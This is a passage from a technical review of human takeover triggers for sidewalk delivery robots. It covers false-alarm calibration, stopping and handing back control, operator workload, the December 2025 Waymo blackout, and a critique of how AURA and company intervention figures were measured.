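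In general, the guarantee is that the probability of any false alarm during a new successful run is at most $\alpha$. It requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new run must therefore come from the same mix of places, weather and equipment as the calibration runs.

At least 19 runs are needed for a rate of 5 percent. With only 18, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th score, which does not exist. Feliren and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in such cases, and an alarm with that threshold never fires.

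The second step, using one score per run, matters because the frames within a run depend on each other. A percentile of the scores from individual time steps, like the threshold Cai and colleagues use in AIM, therefore gives no guarantee for a whole run.

The number of false alarms to expect also depends on the length of a run. Wang and colleagues calibrated InFeR on recordings cut into segments of equal length, so their guarantee applies to each segment. If a segment lasted ten seconds, a 20-minute delivery would have 120 of them, and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would allow an average of six segments with a false alarm per delivery. They argue that the segments are exchangeable because each score depends only on the images in its own segment. But segments from one trip share streets and light, so 100 segments from one trip are less varied than 100 trips.

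The guarantee on the false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected, so a particular set can do worse. If the threshold is the highest score among 29 calibration runs, there is a 23 percent chance that none of those runs scores in the top 5 percent of successful runs, and the real false-alarm rate is then above 5 percent. With 90 runs, that chance falls to 1 percent.

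Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CPNav*, correct for this in a robot that searches for objects. They use 500 simulated runs to set a threshold below which the robot discards possible moves. They want the robot to keep a good route in at least 70 percent of new runs, and to be 99 percent sure of this, they calibrate for a stricter target of about 75 percent.

### What the guarantee leaves out

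The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit misses. A trigger that never fires satisfies it perfectly.

Suppose a designer calibrates AURA's collision test on 29 safe trips. On one of them, the segmentation model labels a shadow as an obstacle and the overlap reaches 30 percent. That one trip raises the threshold from 10 to 30 percent. In the earlier worked example, the test would then flag a wall at about 1.7 meters instead of 2.7, and a pole at 0.9 meters instead of 1.55. At 1.5 meters per second, the robot needs 1.4 meters to stop, so it would hit the pole even though the designer followed the procedure. A collision trigger should therefore also have a minimum warning distance. If no threshold both limits false alarms and gives that much warning, the designer needs a better score.

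A designer who has examples of moments when the robot needed help can set the threshold to limit misses instead. *INSIGHT* (2025) tests thresholds calibrated to miss at most 20 percent of such moments on a robot arm. It also compares results under familiar and changed conditions, because the same assumption applies.

Feliren and colleagues use calibration routes on which the correct action is recorded, and set the threshold from the worst score that action received on each route. At each step, their method keeps every action whose score is within the threshold, and the robot can ask for help if too many remain. On a new route, the correct action stays among the options at every step with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. If the robot asks whenever more than one action remains, it should make a wrong move without asking on at most a share $\alpha$ of routes, but it may have to ask often.

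### When conditions change after calibration

The guarantee may not hold in use if conditions change after calibration. A sidewalk robot calibrated in summer will drive in snow, and a company may send it to a new city or replace its camera. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also lists changes in operator behavior, worn hardware and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee may fail.

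The guidewire study shows that good results in simulation can be misleading when the robot moves to physical models. In simulation, the predictors caught 99.3 to 100 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 0.8 to 6.7 percent of successful runs, including tests on a set of veins not used in training. Robertshaw and colleagues then ran the robot 20 times in 3D-printed models. The predicted risk rose before failures, but it was also high during many successful runs. On the harder of two routes, the average risk in successful runs was above the 50 percent warning threshold for much of the later part.

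The researchers fixed this threshold in advance without conformal calibration, but the same change would have affected a threshold calibrated in the simulator. They suggest that differences in the wire's motion, the timing or the tracked positions raised the scores. Successful runs took about 10 to 13 seconds on average in simulation and 85 to 188 seconds in the physical models. The predictors had worked on new veins, so a trigger that works under one kind of change may still fail under another.

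Feliren and colleagues found a similar problem in navigation, using simulated agents in scans of real buildings. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the correct action always stayed among the options was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. The share fell below the target when the test routes came from new buildings. A delivery robot that moves to a new neighborhood faces a similar change.

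Experiments with robot arms gave similar results. *SAFE* calibrated its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, and its false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. Römer and colleagues used two triggers, each with an average false-alarm limit of 5.5 percent. Raising an alarm when either fired should have produced false alarms in at most 11 percent of successful runs, but it did so in 82 percent. Their tests included deliberately changed objects and positions, and they had also trained one of the triggers on the calibration runs.

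Recalibrating under the new conditions is the obvious remedy. Chen and colleagues ran a separate calibration for their wheeled robot in a simulator set up to match it, including its narrower camera view. This accounts for the differences they knew about, but the guarantee still applies only to simulated rooms.

A delivery company could recalibrate the threshold on recent trips, but it should not use only trips without an alarm. Their scores all lie below the current threshold, so the new threshold would be lower. Each repetition would lower it further and increase false alarms. The company should therefore include trips on which the trigger fired and the supervisor found nothing wrong. It should also search the trips without an alarm for misses, because an alarm log does not contain them.

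## After the trigger: stopping, human response and return of control

An alert prevents harm only if the right response follows within a few seconds. Sometimes a person needs to give the robot a hint or take over driving, and often the robot needs to brake before anyone has looked at the screen.

### AURA's three outcomes

Ma and colleagues let the robot drive a path that passes both tests. If a path fails either test, the policy gets a new instruction or a human takes over fully, and the better choice depends on which test failed.

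When a compliance test fails, a new instruction is an appropriate response. If the policy proposes to go straight over the crosswalk at a street corner, it may be driving well and lack only the information that the operator wants it to turn right. The operator can supply that information by drawing a line, and the policy continues to steer around pedestrians. Driving by joystick would occupy the operator for the whole turn with no added benefit.

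A new instruction may not fix a path that fails the collision test. If the path runs through a bicycle's back wheel, the policy has probably failed to detect the wheel or misjudged the robot's width. It would process the new instruction with the same camera image, so the next path may clip the wheel too. With the joystick, the operator steers using their own judgment instead of relying on the policy.

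Full control also helps when the collision alarm is false. If the segmentation model labels a shadow as an obstacle, every path the operator draws across the shadow fails the test. The robot will not move until someone with the authority to overrule the test does so.

These pairings are not strict. One of the policy's next few paths may miss the bicycle's wheel without human help. If the robot has stopped with a meter to spare, the operator can draw a wide path around the bicycle, and the software can test it before the robot moves. A sensible order would be to let the policy try again for a second, then ask for an instruction, and only then ask for a driver. A compliance failure can also call for an immediate stop, as when the robot makes a wrong turn into a busy road.

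AURA's three outcomes do not include an automatic stop. If a new path is held back, the robot may continue along the last path that passed instead of braking.

### Taking turns or blending

The alternative to a full takeover is continuous blending, in which the robot always combines the human's commands with the machine's. Simply averaging the two can cause a collision, because the average of a safe swerve to the left and a safe swerve to the right can send the robot straight into the obstacle. Averaging the outputs of networks that disagree has the same flaw.

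*Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by predicting several paths the user might want and combining the user's command with the path that best fits it. The system helps little in open space and more when the robot is about to hit something or reach the predicted target.

In a test of the new system, 26 novices used arrow keys to drive a simulated robot to a target among obstacles. Each person made 20 runs without help, 20 with an older method that pushes the robot away from obstacles and toward a guessed target, and 20 with the new system. A run counted as unfinished if the robot had not reached the target after 100 key inputs.

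| Control | Reached the target | Collided | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Older method | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

The new system halved the failures and eliminated the collisions, and 19 of the 26 participants liked it best. But participants noticed that it sometimes overrode them. In some of the unfinished runs, it kept the user from going around the other side of an obstacle, and in others it held the robot near the wrong target. Song and colleagues blame the training data, which came from a path planner instead of people, so the system had not learned some of the movements people make.

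Accepting more unfinished runs to reduce collisions is usually worthwhile. Blending the human's commands with the policy's after an alert keeps the policy involved when the human has been called in to replace it. If the policy has not detected a glass door, its share of the command pushes the robot toward the glass. After a failed collision test, it seems better for the human and the policy to take turns controlling the robot.

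A safety filter beneath the human's commands avoids this problem if it intervenes only to prevent collisions. Song and colleagues tested one with two monkeys that steered a virtual robot through brain implants. Whenever the next command would have caused a collision, the system took full control for three steps, or 0.15 seconds. The filter and the blending together raised the success rate from 42.0 to 71.5 percent.

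### How quickly people regain control

A supervisor who relies on alerts may be doing something else when one arrives. Researchers have studied this mainly with drivers of partly automated cars. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a real car's cockpit surrounded by projection screens. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the participants watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book.

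Roadworks then blocked the lane, and the car signalled the participant to take over. The warning came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead. The participant pressed the brake to take full control, then had to slow down and move into the traffic on the right. Each participant did this 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers.

Roughly 27 percent of the takeovers ended in a collision. This rate is inferred from a later analysis, in which Sun and colleagues sampled 200 of the collisions and put them at about 57.3 percent of the total, implying roughly 349. The scenario was demanding and the participants had driven for only 3.6 years on average, so we can infer little from this rate about ordinary roads. But the collisions do show that an alert several seconds ahead doesn't guarantee a safe takeover, even by someone already behind the wheel.

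Warning people earlier gives them more time, but they lose part of it by taking over more slowly. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that people take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of warning. With 10 seconds of warning instead of 4, they would take 1.2 to 1.8 seconds longer, so they would have 4.2 to 4.8 more seconds left after taking over.

People may also steer or brake poorly in the first seconds after they regain control, so Sun and colleagues built a model that monitors the takeover. It uses the car's recent movements to keep estimating how accurately the driver judges distances, how strongly they react to approaching vehicles and how late they act, and it predicts the next three seconds. In a test on 200 cases that all ended in a collision, the model gave at least one second's warning in 80.5 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for a simple prediction that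 every vehicle keeps its speed and direction. The test didn't measure false alarms because it included no cases without a collision, so a model that always warned would have scored 100 percent.

Unlike these drivers, a remote supervisor sees the scene late over a mobile network, cannot feel the robot move, and may have been looking at a different robot in a different street. The two seconds assumed earlier may be enough for a supervisor who is already watching, but four seconds seems a more cautious assumption for one who is not.

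A human alerted to an imminent collision cannot respond in time to prevent it. At 1.5 meters per second, a robot travels 6 meters during a four-second response. In the earlier worked example, AURA's image test flagged a wall at 2.7 meters and a pole at 1.55 meters, so the robot would hit either one before the human moved the joystick. At 5.8 meters per second, the speed of Coco's new model, the robot would travel 23 meters in the same four seconds.

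### Stop first, then ask

The robot therefore has to brake by itself, and the human handles what follows. Once the robot has stopped, a slow response makes it wait longer but doesn't let it travel any farther. Video delay also matters less, because a stationary robot is where it appears to be on the screen. If the picture is 0.3 seconds old, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second is 45 centimeters past the place the operator sees.

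The alert should help the operator understand the situation quickly. It could show the camera image with the rejected path drawn on it, the reason for the stop and the last few seconds of video. The operator can then dismiss the alert, give the robot an instruction or drive it manually.

If the operator dismisses an alarm after confirming that the dark patch ahead is a shadow, the software should ignore that patch until the robot has crossed it. The rest of the collision test should stay on in case a child walks into the shadow.

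A robot that stops on a wide sidewalk is mostly a nuisance, but one that stops on a crosswalk, in a bike lane or on a railway line, like the robot in Miami, is a dangerous obstacle.

Standards for automated cars have a related difficulty in defining the "minimal risk condition", the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify it as level 3 automation instead of level 4.

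Stopping when a trigger fires can keep a sidewalk robot in the road longer than letting it finish crossing. Suppose a robot is crossing an 8-meter-wide road at 1.5 meters per second, and the compliance trigger fires when it is 5 meters across. If the robot keeps going, it leaves the road two seconds later. If it stops, and the operator needs four seconds to respond and another ten to decide what to do, it stands in the road for 14 seconds and still has 3 meters to cross.

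The robot should resolve as much as possible at the curb. Before it enters the road, it should have a tested path to the far side and any confirmation it needs from the operator. If a compliance alarm goes off while the robot is in the road, it can usually finish crossing before it responds, because a wrong street is easier to correct than a collision with a car. It still has to stop if a collision test fails, because it could hit a pedestrian on the crosswalk.

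If something blocks the way, the robot may have to back up, but a robot with only a front camera cannot see what is behind it. Its request for help should go ahead of every other request in the operator's queue.

### Giving control back

AURA's instructions need no separate return step because the policy keeps driving and each instruction expires. After a full takeover, something has to determine when the policy may drive again.

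AIM, the learned trigger from the section on past interventions, uses different measures for the two directions. It requests help when its learned score is too high, because at that point there is no human action to compare with. While the human drives, the software also computes what the policy would have done. Cai and colleagues return control when

$$\lVert a_r - a_h\rVert^2 \leq \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is again the average squared difference between the policy's action $a_r$ and the human's action $a_h$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.04, as in the earlier example, and the acceleration is the same, two steering commands count as equal when they differ by no more than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

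AIM's simulated human could not lose track of who was driving. With a person at the joystick, the rule could end a takeover at the wrong moment:

- An operator who steers around a pole moves the joystick left and then right, and it passes through the center on the way. If the policy proposes to go straight at that instant, the two actions match and the operator loses control halfway around the pole.
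- An operator who holds the robot still while looking around matches any policy that also proposes to stop.

Requiring a full second of agreement while the robot is moving would prevent most such cases. Waiting until the operator lets go of the joystick or presses a button would be even safer.

An average is also a loose threshold, because a few large disagreements can raise it so much that the policy is within $\epsilon$ for most of the time the human is driving, including the seconds before a mistake.

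A trigger that uses the same threshold for requesting help and for returning control can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the robot drives beside a hedge, and the overlap between its path and the hedge measures 11, 9, 12, 8 and 11 percent in five successive checks. With a single threshold of 10 percent, control switches between robot and human at every check, which produces three takeovers in 0.8 seconds. If the robot requests help above 10 percent but resumes only below 5 percent, the same readings produce one takeover. Thermostats use the same kind of gap, called hysteresis, to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

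During the takeover, the software has to keep testing the path the policy proposes, rather than the one the human is driving, to find out whether the policy is ready. A lower return threshold keeps the human in control for longer, perhaps along the entire hedge. If the threshold is below the readings from ordinary safe driving, the robot never gets control back.

Control can also return to the policy when a particular task is done. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the policy moves a robot arm toward an object by itself. When a detector finds that contact is near and the policy is about to open or close the gripper, the system prompts the user to guide the movement with a joystick. The policy continues once the user has finished the grasp or release. The system notifies the user of each change through an on-screen message and a signal in the joystick, and the user can step in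 at any time by moving the joystick.

On a sidewalk, the equivalent would be to return control once the robot has passed the obstacle that caused the takeover. The signals are worth copying too, because without them the operator may believe the policy is driving when the robot is still under manual control. The robot could then stand still until somebody notices or, worse, keep carrying out the last joystick command while the operator looks away.

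### What false alarms do to the operator

Asking for help too often can cause alert fatigue, as described in the first section. An operator who has dismissed 20 alerts about shadows will probably answer the next one more slowly, leave it unanswered or approve the path without looking.

Dismissing alarms without looking is tempting when few of them are real. In the earlier example with rare takeovers, only 4.5 percent of alarms were real, so an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 95.5 percent of the time. Every error would be a robot that needed help. A company therefore cannot tell whether an operator is paying attention from how often the operator is right.

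The experiment in which participants drove a robot with arrow keys gives some evidence of how people react to unneeded interventions. The older method often steered toward a target the participant was not aiming for. Participants sometimes paused to work out what the robot was doing, and they needed more key inputs and more time than with the newer system. In narrow passages, the older method's pushes made the robot bounce, and participants overcorrected. They rated the older method as less safe than driving alone, although the collision rates were almost the same (5.8 percent with the older method and 5.4 percent alone).

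These participants were driving, not answering alerts, so the experiment did not measure how often people ignore alarms. But within 20 short runs, unwanted interventions changed how people drove and how safe they felt.

A company can check its operators' attention by occasionally showing them recorded alerts with known answers. It can also replace the "OK" button with a choice that requires looking at the picture, such as whether to pass on the left, pass on the right or wait. Both measures take time, and operators with many robots have little to spare.

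### One operator, many robots

The operator's load is the share of an hour that requests take up:

$$\text{load} = \frac{\text{robots}\times\text{requests per robot per hour}\times\text{seconds per request}}{3600}$$

With 20 robots, each making four requests an hour that take one minute to handle, the load is 20 × 4 × 60 / 3,600, or 1.33, so the operator would have to do 80 minutes of work every hour.

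Robots sometimes have to wait for an answer even when the load is below 1, because requests can arrive together. The table is based on the assumptions that each robot drives for an average of 15 minutes between requests, requests come at random, handling times vary around one minute, and a robot stands still until the operator has dealt with its request.

| Robots | Load | Average wait for the operator | Share of time each robot stands still |
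|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 18 s | 8% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 58 s | 12% |
| 15 | 1.00 | 2.3 min | 18% |
| 20 | 1.33 | 5.0 min | 28% |

With 20 robots, the waits stay finite only because a waiting robot does not send new requests. Even with ten robots, the average wait in the queue is about a minute, much longer than the few seconds an operator needs to react.

A false alarm adds as much to the load as a justified request. If three of the four requests per hour are false and a better trigger removes half of those, each robot makes 2.5 requests an hour, and the load for 20 robots falls from 1.33 to 0.83. Handling each request with a 15-second instruction instead of a minute of driving also cuts the load to a quarter.

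The food-delivery service Baemin reports that one remote operator in Seoul can now oversee more than 20 robots, compared with two or three when robot deliveries began in February 2025 (The Korea Times, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. Over the same period, the number of interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth of its initial level.

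Baemin's operator, Woowa Brothers, credits the rise in robots per operator to changes in its monitoring system. The fall in interventions could also explain much of the rise, since the two are about the same size. The monitoring changes and the fall in interventions probably depend on each other. Someone who has to watch every screen cannot look after 20 robots, however rarely they fail, and a system that lets robots request help is little use if the requests fill the whole hour. If each request takes a minute, 20 robots making three requests an hour each would take up all of one operator's time, so the actual request rate must be well below that.

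The headline figure of 99.2 percent is a share of distance. The robots drive over 7,000 kilometers a month by themselves, so humans cover about 56 kilometers. At 1.25 meters per second, that takes about 12 hours, or 3 percent of the 420 hours the service runs each month. But a robot that waits two minutes at a fence for one click adds nothing to the distance, so the figure does not measure how busy the operators are or how long the robots wait. It also does not include misses, which matter more now that nobody watches every robot.

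The driverless taxi company Waymo has even more vehicles per person. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reported in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars each. The agents respond to requests for advice from a car's software, which can use or reject what they suggest. They do not drive, so their work is closer to giving AURA an instruction than to taking over with a joystick.

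### When every robot asks at once

The load formula describes an average hour, so it fails when one event causes many requests at once. Suppose 20 robots each send one request an hour, a comfortable load of 0.33. If a power cut turns off the traffic signals and all 20 robots request help in the same minute, the last one waits 19 minutes for an answer.

This happened to Waymo on a larger scale on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that signals started to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at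 dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars got through most dark signals without difficulty. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. This count includes cars held up by traffic, so not all the stops were at dark signals. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest.

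SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. It also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-responder hotline 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

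Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems. Smith suspects that poor queueing may have added to the delays caused by the shortage of agents. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could have meant clearing a car to proceed when it still had no room to move.

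Waymo has since made several changes:

- An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act before a backlog builds up.
- Staff can mark a region as having a blackout. The cars there get this information and send fewer requests.
- A triage system ranks operational problems by priority.

Marking a region is probably the most useful of these for other fleets, since one human decision replaces hundreds of identical answers. A sidewalk-robot company could mark a region on the first snowy morning of winter, for example. But a shared answer can be wrong at a particular corner, where an individual check might have caught the problem.

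It is hard to know how many of Waymo's confirmation requests were false alarms. The car drove on after 96 percent of stops, but this doesn't show how many cars needed no help, because some may have moved on an agent's instruction. Waymo says it cannot always determine whether the agent's help was necessary without an expert reviewing each stop. Reducing the number of requests would certainly reduce the agents' workload, but how much protection would be lost is unknown.

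Smith raises the possibility that the power cut also took down the mobile network, in which case more staff would not have helped. A robot therefore needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If it is at the curb, it can keep waiting there, out of people's way. If it is in the road and gets no reply within a few seconds, it should move to the nearest sidewalk it can reach on a path that passes the collision test.

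## How takeover triggers have been tested

Ma and colleagues tested AURA on recorded video and on real sidewalks. In the test on recordings, they used the two triggers to estimate how much human work each policy would need. Neither test measured how often the triggers were wrong.

### The replay test

The recorded test uses 29 scenarios in which a VLM labeled every clip "interesting". The VLM was prompted to use that label only for scenes with pedestrians, obstacles, difficult terrain or traffic, and to label a plain drive along a sidewalk "boring". The results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary trips.

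Software plays the recorded frames to a policy, which makes five decisions per second. The policy receives a disturbed goal point, at a random angle of up to 90 degrees to either side and a random distance of up to 10 meters. It predicts a path, and the triggers determine whether a human should take over. If so, the software counts the next 0.2, 1, 2 or 3 seconds as human driving, although no human drives.

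The test has three measures:

- The human operation ratio is the share of time under human control.
- The takeover frequency is the number of takeovers per second.
- The operation frequency is the number of frames per second under human control, which can be at most 5.

The table gives the ratio for each assumed takeover length, and the other two measures for 2-second takeovers. MBRA and CityWalker are earlier policies, and only CityWalker had extra training on the sidewalk data.

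| Policy and guidance | Ratio, 0.2 s | Ratio, 1 s | Ratio, 2 s | Ratio, 3 s | Takeover frequency, 2 s | Operation frequency, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRA, goal point | 15.1% | 30.5% | 41.6% | 48.1% | 0.211 | 2.082 |
| CityWalker, goal point | 19.6% | 40.3% | 54.5% | 60.7% | 0.276 | 2.725 |
| AURA, goal point | 6.0% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 28.0% | 0.116 | 1.122 |
| AURA, text | 7.2% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 0.170 | 0.624 |
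| AURA, arrow | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 11.2% | 0.152 | 0.456 |
| AURA, drawn path | 4.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 0.150 | 0.386 |

The operation frequency is always five times the ratio, so it adds no information. For AURA with a goal point, the frequency is 1.12, which is 22.4 percent of five frames.

The paper's table gives AURA an operation frequency of 1.122 with a goal point and 0.624 with instructions. The paper's text gives 0.96 and 0.498, but these are differences between rows of the table (MBRA's 2.082 minus 1.122, and 1.122 minus 0.624), so the table's values are the correct frequencies.

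The second difference, 0.498, is 44 percent of 1.122, and it is also the source of the paper's best-known result, a reduction of "more than 44%". This is a reduction in the time under human control, although the abstract describes it as a reduction in the frequency of takeovers. The takeover frequency rose by 47 percent, from 0.116 to 0.170 per second.

### What an instruction costs

Takeovers can become more frequent while total time under human control falls only if the average takeover gets shorter. When the robot is given a goal point, the share of time under human control is close to the takeover frequency times two seconds, so the software counts nearly the full length of every takeover. When it is given text, the share is 12.5 percent and the frequency is 0.170 per second, an average of only about 0.7 seconds per takeover.

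Ma and colleagues do not state how much time they count for each instruction. The numbers would fit a count of one frame (0.2 seconds) per instruction and two seconds per full takeover. In that case, about 30 percent of the events with text and about 17 percent of those with a drawn path would be full takeovers.

Nobody types "turn right at the corner" in 0.2 seconds. If every event with text took the human two seconds, the ratio would be 34 percent, which is worse than the 22.4 percent for AURA with only a goal point. On the one-frame reading, instructions save human time only if the operator can give one within these limits:

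| Instruction | Longest time that still saves work |
|---|---|
| Text | 1.0 s |
| Arrow | 1.3 s |
| Drawn path | 1.4 s |

An arrow takes one or two key presses, so it could stay within its limit. A quick mouse stroke might too, but typing a sentence would not. An instruction may still be less tiring than two seconds of steering, and the policy keeps driving while the operator types, but the replay measured neither benefit.

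This problem doesn't arise in the column for 0.2-second takeovers, because on the same reading an instruction and a takeover count equally there. There, text is slightly worse than a goal point (7.2 percent compared with 6.0), while arrows and drawn paths are slightly better.

Takeover frequency rises partly because of how takeovers are counted. A two-second takeover covers ten frames, and further alarms in those frames don't count as new takeovers. When an instruction covers a single frame, the triggers can fire again 0.2 seconds later.

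### What the replay cannot show

In a replay, the policy's decisions don't affect the recorded scene. If the policy steers toward a hedge, the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the sidewalk, where the human drove, so the errors that build up as a real robot drifts never appear. The test also doesn't credit a policy that would have corrected itself half a second later, because the trigger has already fired. Pedestrians in the recording react to the human's driving, not the policy's.

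The disturbed goals cause a different problem, because the compliance trigger can penalize a policy for following its goal. Suppose the human drove straight on and the random goal lies 8 meters to the left. The trigger flags a policy that turns left toward the goal, since it leaves the human's path, but passes one that ignores the goal and follows the sidewalk. This fairly tests how well a policy copes with bad GPS, but ignoring the goal is a fault when the goal is right. To make MIMIC, on which AURA builds, rely more on the scene, He and colleagues hid the goal in half of its training examples. If AURA was trained the same way, that could explain part of its lead over the other policies.

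The instructions are better than a real operator's. The drawn paths come from the same recorded human path that the compliance trigger uses as its reference, so a policy that copies the drawing would pass. Qwen2.5-VL-72B generates the text instructions and is also the judge, so misinterpreting a scene could affect both the instruction and the verdict.

A more basic problem is that the measured takeover rate depends on the trigger as well as the policy. Suppose a policy's path really needs a takeover in 8 percent of frames. A trigger that catches 90 percent of these frames and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest gives a takeover rate of 9.0 percent. One that catches 50 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent gives 4.5 percent, so the same policy appears to need half as many takeovers with the less sensitive trigger.

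Using the same trigger for every policy does not remove this problem, because policies fail in different ways. Suppose one policy takes wrong turns in 6 percent of frames and another would clip thin poles in 10 percent. If the triggers catch 90 percent of the wrong turns but only 40 percent of the pole collisions, the policies score 5.4 and 4.0 percent, and the more dangerous policy gets the lower, better score. The earlier worked example suggests that AURA's pixel test flags poles late.

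### The street trials

Ma and colleagues compared AURA with NoMaD, CityWalker and Google's general-purpose model Gemini in the street trials, which covered 8 scenarios, 16 routes and about 2.8 kilometers. Human supervisors intervened for safety, so the robot completed every route, and the results measure how much help each policy received.

| Measure | AURA | NoMaD | CityWalker | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
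| Human operation ratio | 1.73% | 9.74% | 14.56% | 16.9% |
| Interventions "per 100 meters" | 16.99 | 43.2 | 48.29 | 255.7 |
| Distance off track | 10.5% | 11.3% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Valid share of autonomous time | 89.3% | 89.0% | 80.3% | 63.2% |

The unit of the intervention rate is doubtful. At 16.99 interventions per 100 meters, a human would have stepped in every 6 meters with AURA, and every 40 centimeters with Gemini. The ratio makes this even less plausible. At an assumed 1.25 meters per second, AURA takes 4.7 seconds to drive 5.9 meters, and 1.73 percent of that is 0.08 seconds. No one can take over with a joystick and hand back control in that time. Larger units give more believable takeovers:

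| Interventions per | AURA: one every | Average length | CityWalker: one every | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, as printed | 5.9 m | 0.08 s | 2.1 m | 0.24 s |
| 1 km | 59 m | 0.8 s | 21 m | 2.4 s |
| 10 km | 590 m | 8 s | 210 m | 24 s |

Reading the 48.29 here as interventions per kilometer fits best with an earlier test by He and colleagues, in which CityWalker needed 19 interventions on a 400-meter route, or 47.5 per kilometer.

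*From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), which presents a sidewalk policy called FlowPilot, makes the unit in AURA's table harder to determine. It describes a street test with the same numbers of scenarios and routes and the same total length as AURA's, but gives CityWalker an intervention rate of 0.483, a hundredth of AURA's figure, without a unit. For the definition it cites *CREStE* (2025), which counts interventions per 100 meters and reports rates between 0 and 4.6. On that definition, AURA's rate would be per 10 kilometers. But FlowPilot's simulator results suggest a rate per meter. CityWalker collided in 70 percent of simulated runs on 20-meter routes, or about 0.035 times per meter, and its collision rate in a longer simulated test is also given as 0.035. A rate per meter would again imply an intervention about every two meters in the street test, which is implausible.

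Comparisons within AURA's table do not depend on the unit. AURA needed 61 percent fewer interventions than NoMaD for the same distance, and its share of time under human control was less than a fifth of NoMaD's. The amounts of time are small, however. At 1.25 meters per second, 2.8 kilometers take about 37 minutes, so AURA's 1.73 percent is 39 seconds of human control, and one more takeover of that length would have doubled its share.

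AURA and NoMaD were off track for nearly the same share of the distance, yet humans controlled NoMaD more than five times as much. AURA's errors may have been less dangerous. The operators may also have corrected AURA with instructions, which NoMaD cannot receive, and it is unclear whether the ratio includes the time spent giving them. Or supervisors may have trusted AURA more and waited longer before stepping in. Hiding from them which policy was driving would rule this out.

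### Company figures

Companies have far more driving to report. According to Reuters, Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 delivery robots in American cities, announced a new navigation model in late 2026. Serve said the model had reduced human interventions by a third and increased speed by more than 50 percent in crowded places.

The effect on supervisors' workload depends on whether Serve counts interventions per kilometer or per hour. If it counts them per kilometer, a robot that drives 50 percent faster needs two-thirds as many interventions per kilometer but covers 1.5 times the distance in an hour, so the supervisor gets as many requests per hour from each moving robot as before. The company would still gain, because each intervention would support more deliveries. If Serve counts per hour, the supervisor's work fell by a third, and interventions per kilometer fell by more than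 half. The speed figure applies only to crowded places, so the effect on a whole trip would be smaller.

The announcement, as reported, also leaves out the original number of interventions and what counts as one. Answering a robot's question and steering it out of a road could each count as a single intervention. A company can reduce the count without improving the driving by raising the threshold at which robots ask for help. That would increase the number of misses, which a count of interventions does not include.

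Serve's delivery completion rate, like Baemin's share of distance driven without help, cannot show whether the robots asked for help at the right times. A delivery counts as complete when the customer receives it, so a trip with ten interventions can count the same as one with none. Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports a rate of 99.9 percent for both the second and third quarters, although the robots became 13 percent faster in between.

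### Studies that come closer

Unlike a replay, a simulation can show the consequences of a robot's actions. The FlowPilot researchers ran policies along 36 kilometers of simulated routes through 100 scenes. When a robot failed, for example by hitting something or leaving the sidewalk, the simulator put it back on the route and recorded an intervention. The simulator detected failures from the robot's actual position, so the count did not depend on whether a trigger fired. FlowPilot needed 0.034 interventions per unit of distance, and CityWalker needed 0.055.

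The researchers did not test takeover triggers this way, but such a test would be simple to add. They could run the trigger silently while the policy drives and compare its alarms with the failures that followed.

The same paper compares two ways of starting takeovers, but only through their effect on training. Before any corrections, the policy succeeded in 42 percent of short simulated runs. After training with HG-DAgger, in which a simulated expert decides when to step in, it succeeded in 31 percent. With EnsembleDAgger, which uses disagreement between networks to decide this, it succeeded in 14 percent and needed more intervention data. Success depends on the learning method as well as the timing of takeovers, so the result is weak evidence about either trigger.

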